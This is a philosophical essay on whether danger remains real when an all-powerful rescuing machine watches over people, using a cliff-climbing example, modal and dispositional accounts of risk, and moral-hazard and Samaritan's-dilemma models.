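# Whether danger stays real when an all-powerful protector stands ready to rescue

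## The question and a simple model of rescue

Philosophers of religion, and later writers on superintelligence (machine intelligence far beyond the human level), have asked whether people can still face real danger when a much stronger agent stands ready to save them. Suppose someone is climbing a cliff without a rope, and a machine watches the cliff and can catch anyone who falls. If the climber knows about the machine, her climb may be no more dangerous than walking along a kerb, even if it looks brave from below. If she doesn't know, she fears a death that can't happen, and the machine lets her go on fearing it. If the machine instead promises not to rescue anyone on this cliff, she really can die there, provided it keeps that promise while she falls.

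Such a machine is a protector: an agent able and willing to prevent or undo almost any harm to the people in its care. It is "all-powerful" only in a limited sense. *Omnipotence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that Descartes seems to have thought an omnipotent being could bring about anything, even the impossible. Aquinas, in *Summa Theologica*, placed contradictions outside the scope of omnipotence. He saw no defect of power in this, because a contradiction describes nothing that anyone could do. Most later discussion follows him and takes omnipotence to be maximal power, which no other being could exceed. The machine on the cliff needs only enough power to rescue anyone from any fall with almost no sacrifice.

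Two limits on omnipotence also apply to the machine. It cannot make one climb both deadly and harmless to the same climber, and it cannot change the past. It can repair the harm from a fall by restoring her body, but she still fell. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, power means ability plus opportunity, so a being that circumstances could stop from acting would not count as omnipotent. Fog and distance therefore cannot stop the machine from saving a climber, and any climber who dies on its cliff dies because it did not act.

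The machine can stand in three different relations to the climber:

- A known protector rescues, and everyone is aware that it exists and will do so.
- A hidden protector rescues while people believe that no rescuer exists.
- A protector that has bound itself could rescue, but has undertaken not to do so in some exempt domain, which may be a place, an activity or a period of time.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Three of them come close to this list: a Benevolent Dictator whose rule everybody knows about, a Protector God that hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and a Gatekeeper that interferes as little as necessary. The Gatekeeper is a loose fit because its designers gave it the single goal of preventing a second superintelligence, so its restraint in other matters does not come from a promise to anyone.

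### Where the question came from

An earlier version of the falling climber, with God in place of the machine, appears in Hick's *Philosophy of Religion* (1963). Hick imagined a world without suffering, in which a mountain climber who fell "would float unharmed to the ground" and a murderer's bullets would turn to air. He concluded that such a world would contain no real dangers and that courage would have no point in it. He was writing theodicy, the attempt to reconcile God's goodness with the existence of evil, and wanted to explain why a loving and all-powerful God might hold back. His argument did not need to address the further problem of a rescuer that has already arrived and whose existence people may or may not know about.

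Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, raised that problem in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), in a list of worries about life after superintelligence arrives. He asked whether a transhuman, a person enhanced well beyond present human limits, needs "artificial danger (risk)" to have fun. He leaned towards no, arguing that solving new and complex problems could supply endless fun, and he was content for the emotions tied to personal risk to disappear along with the risks. The loss of altruism bothered him more, since nobody in a world that safe would ever save a loved one's life. One remedy he considered was to replay a rescue in a simulation after erasing the player's memory that it was a simulation. But he saw that if the player had a bad moment, the rules that protect her own choices might require somebody to pull her out. The simulation would then have a hidden protector,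 with no settled rule about when it should step in.

Seven years later, Yudkowsky turned from danger to help in general. *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes living by one's own strength as steering one's own future, at least partly, towards what one prefers. A helper is another agent steering that future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers leave a person plenty of room to steer, because they cannot foresee or exploit every connection between what she does and what happens to her, but a superintelligence might leave her none. Yudkowsky separated two problems that such strong help could cause.

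The first problem is that help can stop a person's choices from affecting the outcome. If the machine will make sure the climber gets home alive whatever she does, her skill no longer determines whether she lives. Yudkowsky found this the more philosophically interesting problem and worked through it with an example about a $250 gift.

The second is that belief in help can remove the pressure to use one's own strength. His example was parents who help their children so much that the children never become strong, for instance by leaving them a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. He cited no study and conceded that not every overhelped child turns out that way, so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence.

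In the cliff example, either problem can occur without the other. A hidden protector causes only the first, because a climber who has never heard of it still has every reason to hold on tightly, while a false rumour of a protector causes only the second. Yudkowsky considered solving the second problem by lying about how reliable the help is, but he rejected this because people may want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. A commenter on the essay asked whether the humans in his scenario know that the helpful machine exists. The answer matters a good deal, but Yudkowsky doesn't give one in the essay. His closing proposal of a world with stable, improved rules and no meddling gods gives some idea of what he would have preferred.

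In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks the wider question of what gives life meaning in a "solved world", where technology has made human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose, including staying alive on a cliff.

Some people want danger to remain. The American psychologist and philosopher William James described this wish in 1899, in *Talks to Teachers on Psychology*, after spending a week at Chautauqua. This was a lakeside assembly for adult education with fine music, good company, no crime and no police. James was relieved to leave, and wrote that he had missed "precipitousness", an element of struggle and danger. Then, from a train, he saw a workman on the edge of a high iron structure, and it struck him that he had been looking at life as a remote spectator. The workman might well have preferred a net, as many people would, and Yudkowsky in 2002 thought life no less meaningful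 for someone who is never afraid of snakes. But whether or not danger is good, the problem of the protector arises as soon as some people want it and the protector has to decide what to do about their wish.

### Hazard, rescue and what is left

In ordinary use, "danger" can mean both the cliff and the chance of dying on it. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a cliff or a virus, whether or not anyone stands ready to help. *Hazard*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), similarly defines the term as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Residual danger is the chance of harm that remains after accounting for rescue. UNDRR's *Residual risk* (2017) defines a similar concept, the disaster risk that remains even when effective protective measures are in place.

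Safety engineers distinguish inherent safety from secondary prevention, according to *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Inherent safety eliminates a hazard, as when a factory replaces a flammable material with one that does not burn. Secondary prevention keeps the hazard but reduces the risk, as fire extinguishers do. The machine practises an extreme form of secondary prevention. It could eliminate the hazard by levelling the cliff, but that would leave nothing to climb.

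The danger that remains depends on the machine's rescue policy, the rule for when it intervenes, for whom, and against which losses. If the policy covers deadly falls but not broken ankles, the climber runs no risk of death but the full risk of a broken ankle. A figure for residual danger therefore means little unless it specifies the loss. The calculations below measure the risk of death.

Let p be the chance that the climber has a fall that would kill her if nobody helped, and let r be the chance that rescue comes if she does. Then

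residual danger = p(1 − r).

Suppose p is 2%. With no rescuer, r is 0 and the residual danger is 0.02 × 1, or 2%, which is about twenty deaths in a thousand climbs. With a rescuer who catches nine falls in ten, r is 0.9 and the residual danger is 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%, which is about two deaths in a thousand climbs. With a rescuer who never fails, r is 1 and the residual danger is zero, even though the cliff is just as high as in the other two cases.

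Engineers multiply probabilities for the same reason. In Purdue University's material on layers of protection, an accident requires an initiating event and the failure of every layer that should have stopped it. But multiplying the separate probabilities can mislead when failures share a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all.

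In the cliff example, this mistake would be to take r from the machine's average performance over all climbs. Suppose half of all climbs take place in storms, with a 3.8% chance of a deadly fall, and half in calm weather, with a 0.2% chance, so the average is still 2%. The rescue policy covers every fall in calm weather but only 80% of falls in storms. Averaged over climbs, r is 0.9, and the formula gives 0.2%. The true figure is half of 3.8% × 0.2, or 0.38%, nearly twice as much. The formula holds only if r is the chance of rescue for the falls that happen, which here is 0.81.

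Yudkowsky's first problem shows up in the arithmetic. Suppose the climber can halve p, from 2% to 1%, by taking more care. Without a rescuer, her care lowers her chance of dying by one percentage point. When r is 0.9, it lowers it by a tenth of a point. When r is 1, it doesn't lower it at all, and her survival no longer counterfactually depends on her care, meaning that she would have survived even if she had chosen differently.

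His second problem concerns the chance of rescue that the climber expects, q, which the formula leaves out. The danger she believes she faces is p(1 − q). If the protector never fails when it intervenes, the three arrangements differ on the 2% cliff as follows.

| Arrangement | Actual chance of rescue (r) | Expected chance of rescue (q) | Danger she faces | Danger she believes she faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
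| Known protector | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden protector | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Bound protector, exempt cliff | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

She faces a danger and judges it correctly only in the last row, which assumes she believes the machine's promise. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the machine will break it and catch her, she will think the danger is 1% when it is 2%, and may climb less carefully than the real danger warrants.

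The table also holds p fixed, which is doubtful. Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear or prevent the loss, and a climber who counts on rescue may fall more often. If r is 0.9, her chance of a fall that would be deadly without rescue would have to rise tenfold, from 2% to 20%, before her risk of death returned to its original level. If r is 1, she can't die from a fall however careless she is, so any objection to moral hazard has to be about its effect on the climbing itself.

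### The dilemma

The following argument sets out the case against the protector. Premises 3 and 4 state the dilemma that a protector that always rescues is either known or hidden, and that each case leads to a problem. Premises 5 to 7 rule out ways to escape it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, so each premise is followed by a question that tests it, except premise 2, which only sets r to 1 in the formula.

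1. A danger is real only if some residual danger remains. (What makes a danger real?)
2. A protector that catches every deadly fall leaves no residual danger of death.
3. If people know of such a protector, their risks become a performance. (How does a known protector change conduct and fear?)
4. If they do not know of it, the protector is deceiving them, and the deception wrongs them. (Could a hidden protector stay hidden, what would give it away, and does hiding wrong the people it protects?)
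5. Nothing short of a binding promise not to rescue will keep danger real in an acceptable way. (Could fixed rules, partial rescue or rescue by chance do it?)
6. An all-powerful protector cannot bind itself by such a promise. (Is there any way in which it could?)
7. Even if it could, people would die whom it might have saved at almost no cost, and nothing they gained would justify those deaths. (What would the promise cost, and who would pay?)
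8. Therefore no acceptable arrangement keeps danger real while an all-powerful protector stands by.

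## What makes a danger real

According to Premise 1, a danger is real only if there is some residual danger. A climber could object that, with or without the machine, the cliff is just as high and a fall from it is the kind of event that kills people. Whether she is right depends on what danger is. Philosophers have measured it by how probable a harm is, how easily the harm could happen, or a thing's lasting power to cause it.

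### How probable the harm is

The formula p(1 − r) expresses the probability account, on which more probable harms are riskier. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) treats this as the orthodox view. On this account, if r is 1, the danger of death is zero, and premise 1 is true almost by definition.

Suppose instead that r is just short of 1, and the machine misses one fall in a million. On the 2% cliff, the climber's chance of dying is then 0.02 × 0.000001, or two in a hundred million, which no sensible climber would worry about. But if people made ten billion such climbs, about two hundred would end in death, so a risk that each climber can ignore may still make some deaths in the population almost certain.

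Ebert and colleagues hold that a judgement of risk always involves a body of evidence, usually that of the person making it. If the protector is hidden, the climber's chance of death is 2% on her evidence and zero on the machine's. So when she thinks "this could kill me", she may be judging correctly given what she knows.

Both figures are useful. If a man plays Russian roulette with a revolver he doesn't know is empty, he makes an appalling decision even though the game can't kill him. His decision should be judged by his own evidence, but whether he is in danger depends on whether the revolver is loaded. Premise 1 is about danger, so it needs the figure based on the fuller evidence. By that figure, the hidden protector has removed the danger of death from the cliff.

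### How easily the harm could happen

Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, thinks that probability misses an important part of risk. *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard, 2022) defends the view that the risk of a harm depends on how much about the actual world would have to change for the harm to occur. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and it is close if it differs little from the actual world. Pritchard asks the reader to imagine a lottery that everyone has to enter and whose winner dies horribly. Each person's chance of winning is astronomically low, but only a few coloured balls would have to settle differently for any given person to win. Pritchard concludes that everyone is at high risk.

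Pritchard also makes the point with an example of two bombs. One will explode if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery, at odds of about fourteen million to one. The other will explode only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. He stipulates that the odds are the same for both bombs, but still judges the lottery bomb far riskier.

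The machine on the cliff resembles the backup safety systems that Pritchard discusses. He argues that if a second system starts when the first one fails, a disaster becomes more remote as well as less likely. The first system here is the climber's grip, which could easily fail, since one wet hold would be enough. But she dies only if she slips and the machine also fails to catch her, so her death is at least as remote as the nearest world in which the machine fails.

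Suppose two cliffs are each guarded by a machine that fails to catch one fall in ten million. The first machine fails when a stray particle flips a single bit in its memory at the wrong moment. The second fails only when several separate systems break down in the same second, each for its own unusual reason. On the probability account, the two cliffs are equally dangerous. On the modal account, danger depends on how small a change would kill the climber, so the first cliff is still seriously dangerous and the second is hardly dangerous at all. The modal account therefore allows danger to be real even when the probability of rescue, r, is very close to 1.

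Circumstances cannot stop an all-powerful protector from acting, so the climber dies only in worlds where it chooses to let her. How close those worlds are to the actual one depends on the protector's character and on how it arrived at its rescue policy. If one more argument would have persuaded it to leave climbers alone, her death is a close possibility, even if it will in fact catch everyone who ever falls. If it would have to be a wholly different kind of agent to let her die, her death is a remote possibility. The modal account is therefore awkward for anyone who wants to keep danger real, because it implies that a more reliably kind protector leaves less danger.

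The evidence for the account is mixed. Ebert and colleagues presented the bomb cases to 105 people. Respondents tended to prefer the second bomb, as Pritchard would expect, but most judged the two risks equal. The researchers also suggest some ordinary reasons for the preference. A lottery draw is easier to picture than a Polish-speaking Queen, and the odds given for the second bomb look like guesswork. The stated probability is probably also far too high. Using a bookmaker's quote of 5,000 to 1 on a similar football result, the researchers estimate the chance of the second explosion at closer to one in 125 billion.

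Their main objection is more troublesome. No possible world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself, so on the modal account any harm that actually happens was at the highest possible risk of happening. A builder about to drill into the wall of an old house may want to know the risk that it contains asbestos. If it does, the modal risk is already at its maximum, so he can't judge the risk low without presupposing that the wall contains no asbestos. Pritchard replies that the actual risk differs from a person's best estimate of it on limited information. This doesn't help the builder much, because to estimate that the risk is low he still needs good reason to think there is no asbestos in the wall, and often he has good reason only to think it unlikely.

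Ebert and colleagues propose a normic account to avoid this problem. It measures risk by how abnormal the harm would be, meaning how much it would call for a special explanation. If an unroped climber slips and dies, the slip explains the death. If she dies under the machine's care, people will want to know what went wrong. A dependable protector therefore makes the risk of death low on this account too, and the risk can have been low even if she does die, because abnormal things sometimes happen. The flipped bit now counts as low risk, since it would need explaining. They explore using normality alongside probability, and do not want it to replace probability.

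### What the cliff has the power to do

The climber's objection is strongest if danger is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass sitting untouched on a shelf is still fragile because, on the simplest analysis, it would break if someone struck it. By the same analysis, a cliff is deadly only if people who fell from it would die, so the machine's cliff is not deadly.

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, credits C. B. Martin with refuting the simple analysis. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, connected to a wire. In one version the wire is live, but the device makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it. The wire really is live until then, although nobody who touched it would get a shock. Lewis calls such a disposition finkish, meaning that it would vanish as soon as anything put it to the test. He adds that the device need not be exotic or instantaneous, since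 a fast circuit breaker could cut the current before it had flowed long enough to kill.

Lewis's own example closely resembles the machine on the cliff. A sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, resolved to cast a spell that makes it unbreakable if anything ever strikes it. Until then he does nothing to it. The glass would not break if struck, yet it is an exact copy of the other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, so exact copies under the same laws of nature share them, and he concludes that the sorcerer's glass is fragile too. By the same reasoning, if an unwatched cliff is deadly, so is a watched cliff of the same rock and height.

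Protection can also block a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a fragile glass in packing material, an example Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird used against the simple analysis. The glass stays fragile, but the packing keeps it from breaking when struck. Johnston called this masking, and Bird compared the packing to an antidote.

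A machine that catches the climber in mid-air is a mask, because the rock stays hard and her body stays breakable throughout. If the machine turned the ground to foam as she slipped, it would be a fink. It could also leave the cliff alone and harden her body as she fell. Lewis considers a similar case, in which a disc is disposed to cause a sensation of yellow in a person who comes near it. If coming near the disc changed the person so that he had no such sensation, Lewis would call the person's disposition to respond finkish, but the disc would still be disposed to affect him as he would have been without the change. Likewise, the cliff would still be deadly to bodies like hers before it was hardened.

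If Lewis is right, a cliff can be deadly when r is 1. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen would disagree. They argue that a packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Lewis leaned towards a similar description of the packed glass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that description is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the sorcerer, because an unpacked copy of the same glass is plainly disposed to break when struck.

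The quarrel is partly about whether all dispositions are intrinsic. Park reports that Johnston, George Molnar and Lewis think they are, and that Jennifer McKitrick thinks some are not. Vulnerability is a good candidate for an exception. A town becomes more vulnerable when the army camped outside to defend it leaves, even if nothing in the town has changed. The climber's vulnerability to a deadly fall seems to work the same way, since it depends on whether the machine is present.

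The cliff can be deadly while she is safe on it, just as a snake can be deadly while a visitor is safe behind thick glass. This explains why her objection sounds right, but it doesn't give her the danger she wanted, because a person who wants danger wants to be exposed to the hazard. The dispositional account describes the hazard, while premise 1 is about what the hazard could do to her. The premise therefore still holds, though Pritchard adds one correction. A very small residual chance may matter more than its size suggests if very little would have to change for her to die.

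### The $250 gift

Even if her life is not at stake, the climber may care about how much of the outcome is her own doing. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* gives an example involving money. A very powerful AI predicts that a person, left alone, will earn $999,750. To make sure she has at least $1,000,000, it gives her $250. She then earns the $999,750, which leaves open how much of her fortune she made herself.

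One answer simply divides up the money. She made 99.975% of it and the AI contributed the other 0.025%. Call this the share view.

The other answer, the steering view, depends on what would have happened if she had been idle. The AI would have foreseen it and given her the full $1,000,000. Whatever she earned, up to that amount, her total would have been the same, so her effort did not steer it.

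A defender of the share view can reply that the AI hands over $250 and then leaves, so if she stops working after that, she ends up with $250. Defenders of the steering view answer with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. People who take only the closed box treat the prediction as depending on the choice they are about to make. Someone who reasons this way about the gift will say that if she had decided to stay idle, the AI would have predicted it and given her $1,000,000.

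The two views disagree more sharply when the gift is larger. Suppose the AI gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does, and she earns another $999,750, for a total of $1,999,750. She has now made only about half of her money on the share view, but on the steering view she has more control than before, because every dollar she earned added a dollar to the total. If she earns E by herself, she ends up with the larger of E and $1,000,000 under the first AI's policy, and with E + $1,000,000 under the second's. Raising E from zero to $500,000 therefore adds nothing to her total under the first policy and $500,000 under the second.

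Yudkowsky saw a drawback to the steering view, which is that a helper would have to satisfy preferences about its own reasoning as well as its actions. If the second AI had chosen its gift because it wanted her to end with exactly $1,999,750, she would have lost control again, even though the gift was the same size. He accepted this requirement for the way a person lives her life, but not for a goal such as curing cancer, where he wouldn't care who found the cure. One commenter suggested a simpler test that ignores the AI's reasoning. The test is to ask what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less, and whether the difference in outcome would have matched the difference in effort. Another commenter thought she already had plenty of control, since one choice led to a working life that made her rich and the other to a fortune and idleness.

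A protector that prevents every death follows the first policy, with survival as the guaranteed minimum. It also differs from the AI in a way that weakens the share view. The AI leaves after making its gift, so the recipient's effort later affects even the total. The protector stays on the cliff, so the climber couldn't die by letting go at any point in the climb. But survival isn't the only outcome, as the second commenter's reply suggests. Whether she reaches the top and how well she climbs still depend on her.

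### A watcher who never acts

Suppose the climber never slips, and the machine watches her whole climb without doing anything. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, described a watcher of this kind in 1969. In his example, Black wants Jones to make a certain decision, and will force him to make it if Jones shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Jones makes the decision for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he did, even though he could not have done anything else.

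There is a good case that the machine changed nothing either. It didn't move her muscles or hold any of her weight, and a film of the climb would look the same if the machine had been switched off. If Jones deserves credit or blame for his decision, she surely deserves credit for her climb.

But the machine did make a difference, because without it a slip at the hardest move would have killed her. An insured homeowner whose house did not burn down last year still had less to lose than an uninsured neighbour. In the same way, the climber had less to lose than someone on an unwatched cliff, although both got home unhurt.

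These answers are compatible because one concerns achievement and the other concerns danger. The climb was her achievement, and she did not risk her life on it. Frankfurt's argument supports the first claim, since responsibility may depend only on what actually led a person to act. But danger also depends on what could have happened, since otherwise no climber who came home would ever have been in danger.

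Black also controls more than the machine does. Critics of Frankfurt have looked for some small alternative that Jones still has, such as beginning to decide the other way before Black steps in. The climber has a large alternative, since she can fall, hang in the machine's grip in front of her friends, and go home without having climbed the cliff.

### With and without a rope

A rope gives climbers limited protection, which they can choose to go without. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Pritchard discusses Alex Honnold, who climbed the sheer face of El Capitan without a rope. Honnold had trained for the climb for most of his life, and Pritchard doubts that he was likely to die. If he had been, Pritchard thinks, someone should have stopped him. The climb was still very risky because the slightest misplaced foot would have killed him.

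If Honnold made the same moves with a rope, only the consequences of a mistake would change. The holds would be as small and the wall as steep, and he might fall just as often. But he would die only if he slipped and the rope or its anchors failed, which makes his death both less likely and a more remote possibility.

An unroped climber achieves more than a roped one if the achievement includes keeping control when a mistake would be fatal, a skill the roped climber does not have to show. One could object that the climbing is identical and the unroped climber has only accepted a worse consequence for a mistake. By the same reasoning, a pianist does not play a sonata better because someone will shoot her if she misses a note. That seems right about the music but less convincing about the pianist, who would have shown remarkable composure. How much the danger adds therefore depends on whether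 the activity is meant to test composure.

Pritchard's other example shows that a person can take a serious risk with no danger of death. He describes Miles Davis improvising at the edge of his ability, where the performance could easily fail. A protector that saves lives would not change that risk. A roped climber could also still attempt a route at the limit of her ability, and perhaps a harder one than she would dare to try alone.

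Pritchard distinguishes actual risk from risk judged on limited information. Honnold would face little actual risk of death if a protector were hidden below him, but he would have every reason to judge the risk high. His decision to climb would be as brave as it would be without one. If he later learned about the protector, though, he could no longer truthfully say that he had come close to dying.

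### A civilization with nothing left to decide

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky asks a similar question about a whole society, the Culture of Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its people live in comfort for about four hundred years, and artificial superintelligences called Minds run the large ships and population centres. The one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is the wish not to feel useless, so it sends people out to improve less advanced civilizations. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could do this work better and faster. He compares the humans to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who help defeat the White Witch although the lion Aslan could have done it without them.

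He complains that the Minds have taken over the role of main character. He would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds nearby, so that people could grow more intelligent at their own pace and make their own future. Failing that, he would create people with different emotions, who would not mind being overshadowed. He also doubts that rescuing others could give life a lasting purpose, because a successful rescuer eventually runs out of people to rescue.

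Several readers were unpersuaded. One pointed out that people still hold chess competitions, although computers play better. Another recalled a scene in Banks's *Look to Windward* in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, but denies that this diminishes his achievement, and the reader remembered a comparison with climbing a mountain that a helicopter could reach. These replies work well for activities that people value for their own sake, but less well for defending a city or stopping an epidemic, where people mainly want the city or the patients to survive.

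Another reader answered differently for goals of that kind, saying that people call a plumber when a tap breaks and do not mourn their lost self-reliance. Yudkowsky concedes much the same point in his remark about cancer. His complaint still applies when people care about the result and also want to bring it about themselves, as parents often do when they protect their children. A protector that guarantees the result takes away part of what they wanted, and the examples of the chess players and the plumber do not show otherwise.

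One reader said he would never be the main character anyway, and did not see why he should care whether the main character was a human or a Mind. Someone else argued that removing the Minds would only postpone the problem, since the first person to become as intelligent as a Mind could make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Yudkowsky suggested separating people who grew too fast from the rest, or slowing down their experience of time. Either measure would need an authority strong enough to enforce it, and such an authority seems much like another protector.

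The Minds do much more than prevent deaths, however. A protector that only kept humanity from dying out would leave people responsible for how they governed themselves and what they discovered or built, and they could still fail badly at all of it.

### Which losses stay real

A climber whom a machine protects only from deadly falls can still break an ankle. She can also fail to reach the top, and she may be ashamed of failing. Being rescued can even cause shame, since everyone can see that the machine had to catch her. Widening the rescue policy to cover broken ankles would remove the danger of injury too. The machine could also guarantee that she reached the top by carrying her there whenever she got stuck, but then she would no longer have a climb that she could fail.

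The table below applies to a protector that prevents every death but no other loss, and that would have to be a very different agent to let anyone die.

| Account | Death | Injury | Failure | Shame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | No danger, because r is 1 | Real, because r is 0 for injuries | Real, and greater on harder routes | Real if failing or needing rescue would shame her |
| Modal | Remote, because the protector could not easily have let her die | Real, because one wet hold could cause it | Real, especially near the limit of her ability | Real if she could easily fail and would mind |
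| Dispositional | The cliff can still kill, but rescue masks this power | The cliff can still injure, and nothing masks this power | The route can still defeat her | She is still disposed to feel shame |
| What her own acts settle | Nothing about whether she survives | Much of whether she gets hurt | Most of whether she reaches the top | Part of it, since other people's opinions also count |

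## How a known protector changes conduct and fear

According to premise 3, if people know a protector will always catch them, their risks become a performance. This could mean that they stop acting like people in danger, or that they stop feeling afraid. A climber might skip testing her holds and still be terrified, or test every one from habit and feel nothing, so evidence about her conduct is not enough to establish whether she is afraid.

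### What care is worth to the climber

Moral hazard arises on the machine's cliff because taking care requires time and trouble. Suppose that on each climb the climber can test each hold and turn back if the rock is wet. The time and trouble amount to a loss of 10 units for her, and the care cuts her chance of a deadly fall from 2% to 0.5%. Her death would be a loss of 1,000 units to her. These numbers are made up for illustration.

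Without a rescuer, her expected loss from death is 20 units if she is careless (2% of 1,000) and 5 units if she is careful. Care saves her 15 units and costs 10, so she takes it. If a known protector catches a share r of deadly falls, care saves her only 15(1 − r), but it still costs 10. She takes care only as long as

15(1 − r) > 10,

which means as long as r is below 1/3.

Once the chance of rescue, r, passes 1/3, she stops taking care, and her chance of a fall that would kill her without a rescue rises from 0.5% to 2%. Her chance of dying is then 2% × (1 − r), which stays above the 0.5% she faced when she was careful and had no rescuer until r reaches 3/4.

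| Chance of rescue (r) | Her expected cost with care | Her expected cost without care | Does she take care? | Deaths per 1,000 climbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 20 | Yes | 5 |
| 0.3 | 13.5 | 14 | Yes | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 13 | 12 | No | 12 |
| 0.75 | 11.25 | 5 | No | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 2 | No | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | No | 0 |

A rescuer with r between 1/3 and 3/4 therefore increases deaths but leaves the climber better off by her own valuation. When r is 0.4, seven more climbs in a thousand end in death than with no rescuer. She loses 7 units on average from the added risk but gains 10 by no longer taking care. Someone who objects to the extra deaths must argue that she left something out, such as her family's grief, or that she values her life too little.

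She can also misjudge the chance of rescue. If she believes it is above 1/3, she stops taking care, whatever the true chance is. If the true chance is below 1/4, this leaves her worse off than if she had never heard of a rescuer. A false rumour of a perfect protector would raise deaths from five to twenty per thousand climbs.

The result also depends heavily on how much she values her life. If she counts death as a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, she takes care until r reaches 14/15, or about 0.93. The rescuer is then so reliable that even careless climbing leads to only about 1.3 deaths per thousand climbs, well below the original five. With these accident rates, no level of reliability increases deaths once she considers death more than about 267 times as bad as the burden of taking care. Extra deaths are therefore an objection only to unreliable rescuers, and only where people find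 care burdensome compared with what it protects.

When rescue is certain (r = 1), nobody dies and nobody takes care, so an objection to a perfect protector must rest on something other than deaths from carelessness. The climber may lose a skill she no longer needs, and she no longer has any influence over whether she lives. Or the protector may one day fail.

The chance that a protector will fail is a weaker objection to relying on it than it looks. Suppose climbers make a thousand climbs a year and rely on a machine that catches every fall for ninety-nine years, then breaks down without warning for one. Twenty climbers die that year, compared with five in a year when nobody relied on a machine. But without the machine, about five hundred careful climbers would have died over the century. The breakdown would cancel the benefit only if about half the climbs that year ended in death, which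 is unlikely even if climbers had forgotten most of what they knew. The objection is much stronger when people could not recover from a single bad year, such as when a whole city has let its flood defences decay.

She may stay careful even with a perfect protector against death, because care also protects her from other harms. Suppose the machine does not prevent broken ankles, a broken ankle would be a loss of 200 units to her, and care cuts the chance of one from 10% to 4%. Care then reduces her expected loss by 12 units, which is more than the 10 units she loses by taking care, so she will be careful although no fall can kill her.

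### The Samaritan's dilemma

In the model, the machine offers a fixed chance of rescue, but a benevolent machine might care how she behaves, and she might take advantage of its benevolence. The American economist James Buchanan analysed this kind of relationship in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. His Samaritan wants to help someone but also wants that person to work, while the recipient would rather take the help and work less.

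Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's payoffs. In the version below, the machine replaces the Samaritan, and taking care replaces working. Each cell ranks the outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), first for the machine and then for the climber.

| | Climber takes care | Climber takes no care |
|---|---|---|
| Machine rescues | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Machine does not rescue | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

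The climber's ranking agrees with the model of care. Her expected cost is 0 if she is careless and the machine rescues her, 10 if she is careful and it would rescue her, 15 if she is careful and alone, and 20 if she is careless and alone.

The machine does better by rescuing her whether she takes care (4 rather than 2) or not (3 rather than 1). She can work this out, so she takes no care and the machine rescues her, which is the top right cell. Sescon notes that it makes no difference who moves first. The machine would prefer the top left cell, where she takes care and it rescues her, but it can only pressure her by threatening not to rescue her, and the threat won't work if she doubts the machine would carry it out.

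Buchanan's remedy was for the Samaritan to accept some pain now in return for better conduct later. According to ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, he called this strategic courage and thought modern people too soft to show it. The remedy suits charity better than the cliff. A recipient who goes without help this month can look for work next month, but a climber who falls to her death cannot change her conduct. The machine would have to let her die to teach other climbers.

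Sescon also describes a passive version of the dilemma, in which the helper would rather not help someone who is making an effort. This fits a machine that prefers to stay out of people's lives when they can manage alone. The game now has two stable outcomes: either the person takes care and the machine leaves her alone, or she takes no care and it rescues her. She prefers the second, and can push the machine into it by being visibly careless from the start.

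In both versions, the machine faces a dilemma only if it minds her carelessness. ProMarket explains that Buchanan gave his Samaritan no pleasure in helping for its own sake, because enough of that pleasure would leave the Samaritan content with an idle recipient. *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, an analysis of his model, similarly finds that the dilemma comes from the Samaritan's dislike of helping someone who gives nothing back, and that altruism alone does not produce it. It also finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. According to *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, if the Samaritan is altruistic enough, the outcome Buchanan deplored is efficient, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

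A machine that doesn't mind catching careless climbers therefore has no reason to change anything for its own benefit. To justify a change, it would need a reason to think that care is good for the climbers, and they have already decided that it isn't worth 10 units. They might be wrong, particularly if careless climbing slowly destroys a skill they will later wish they had.

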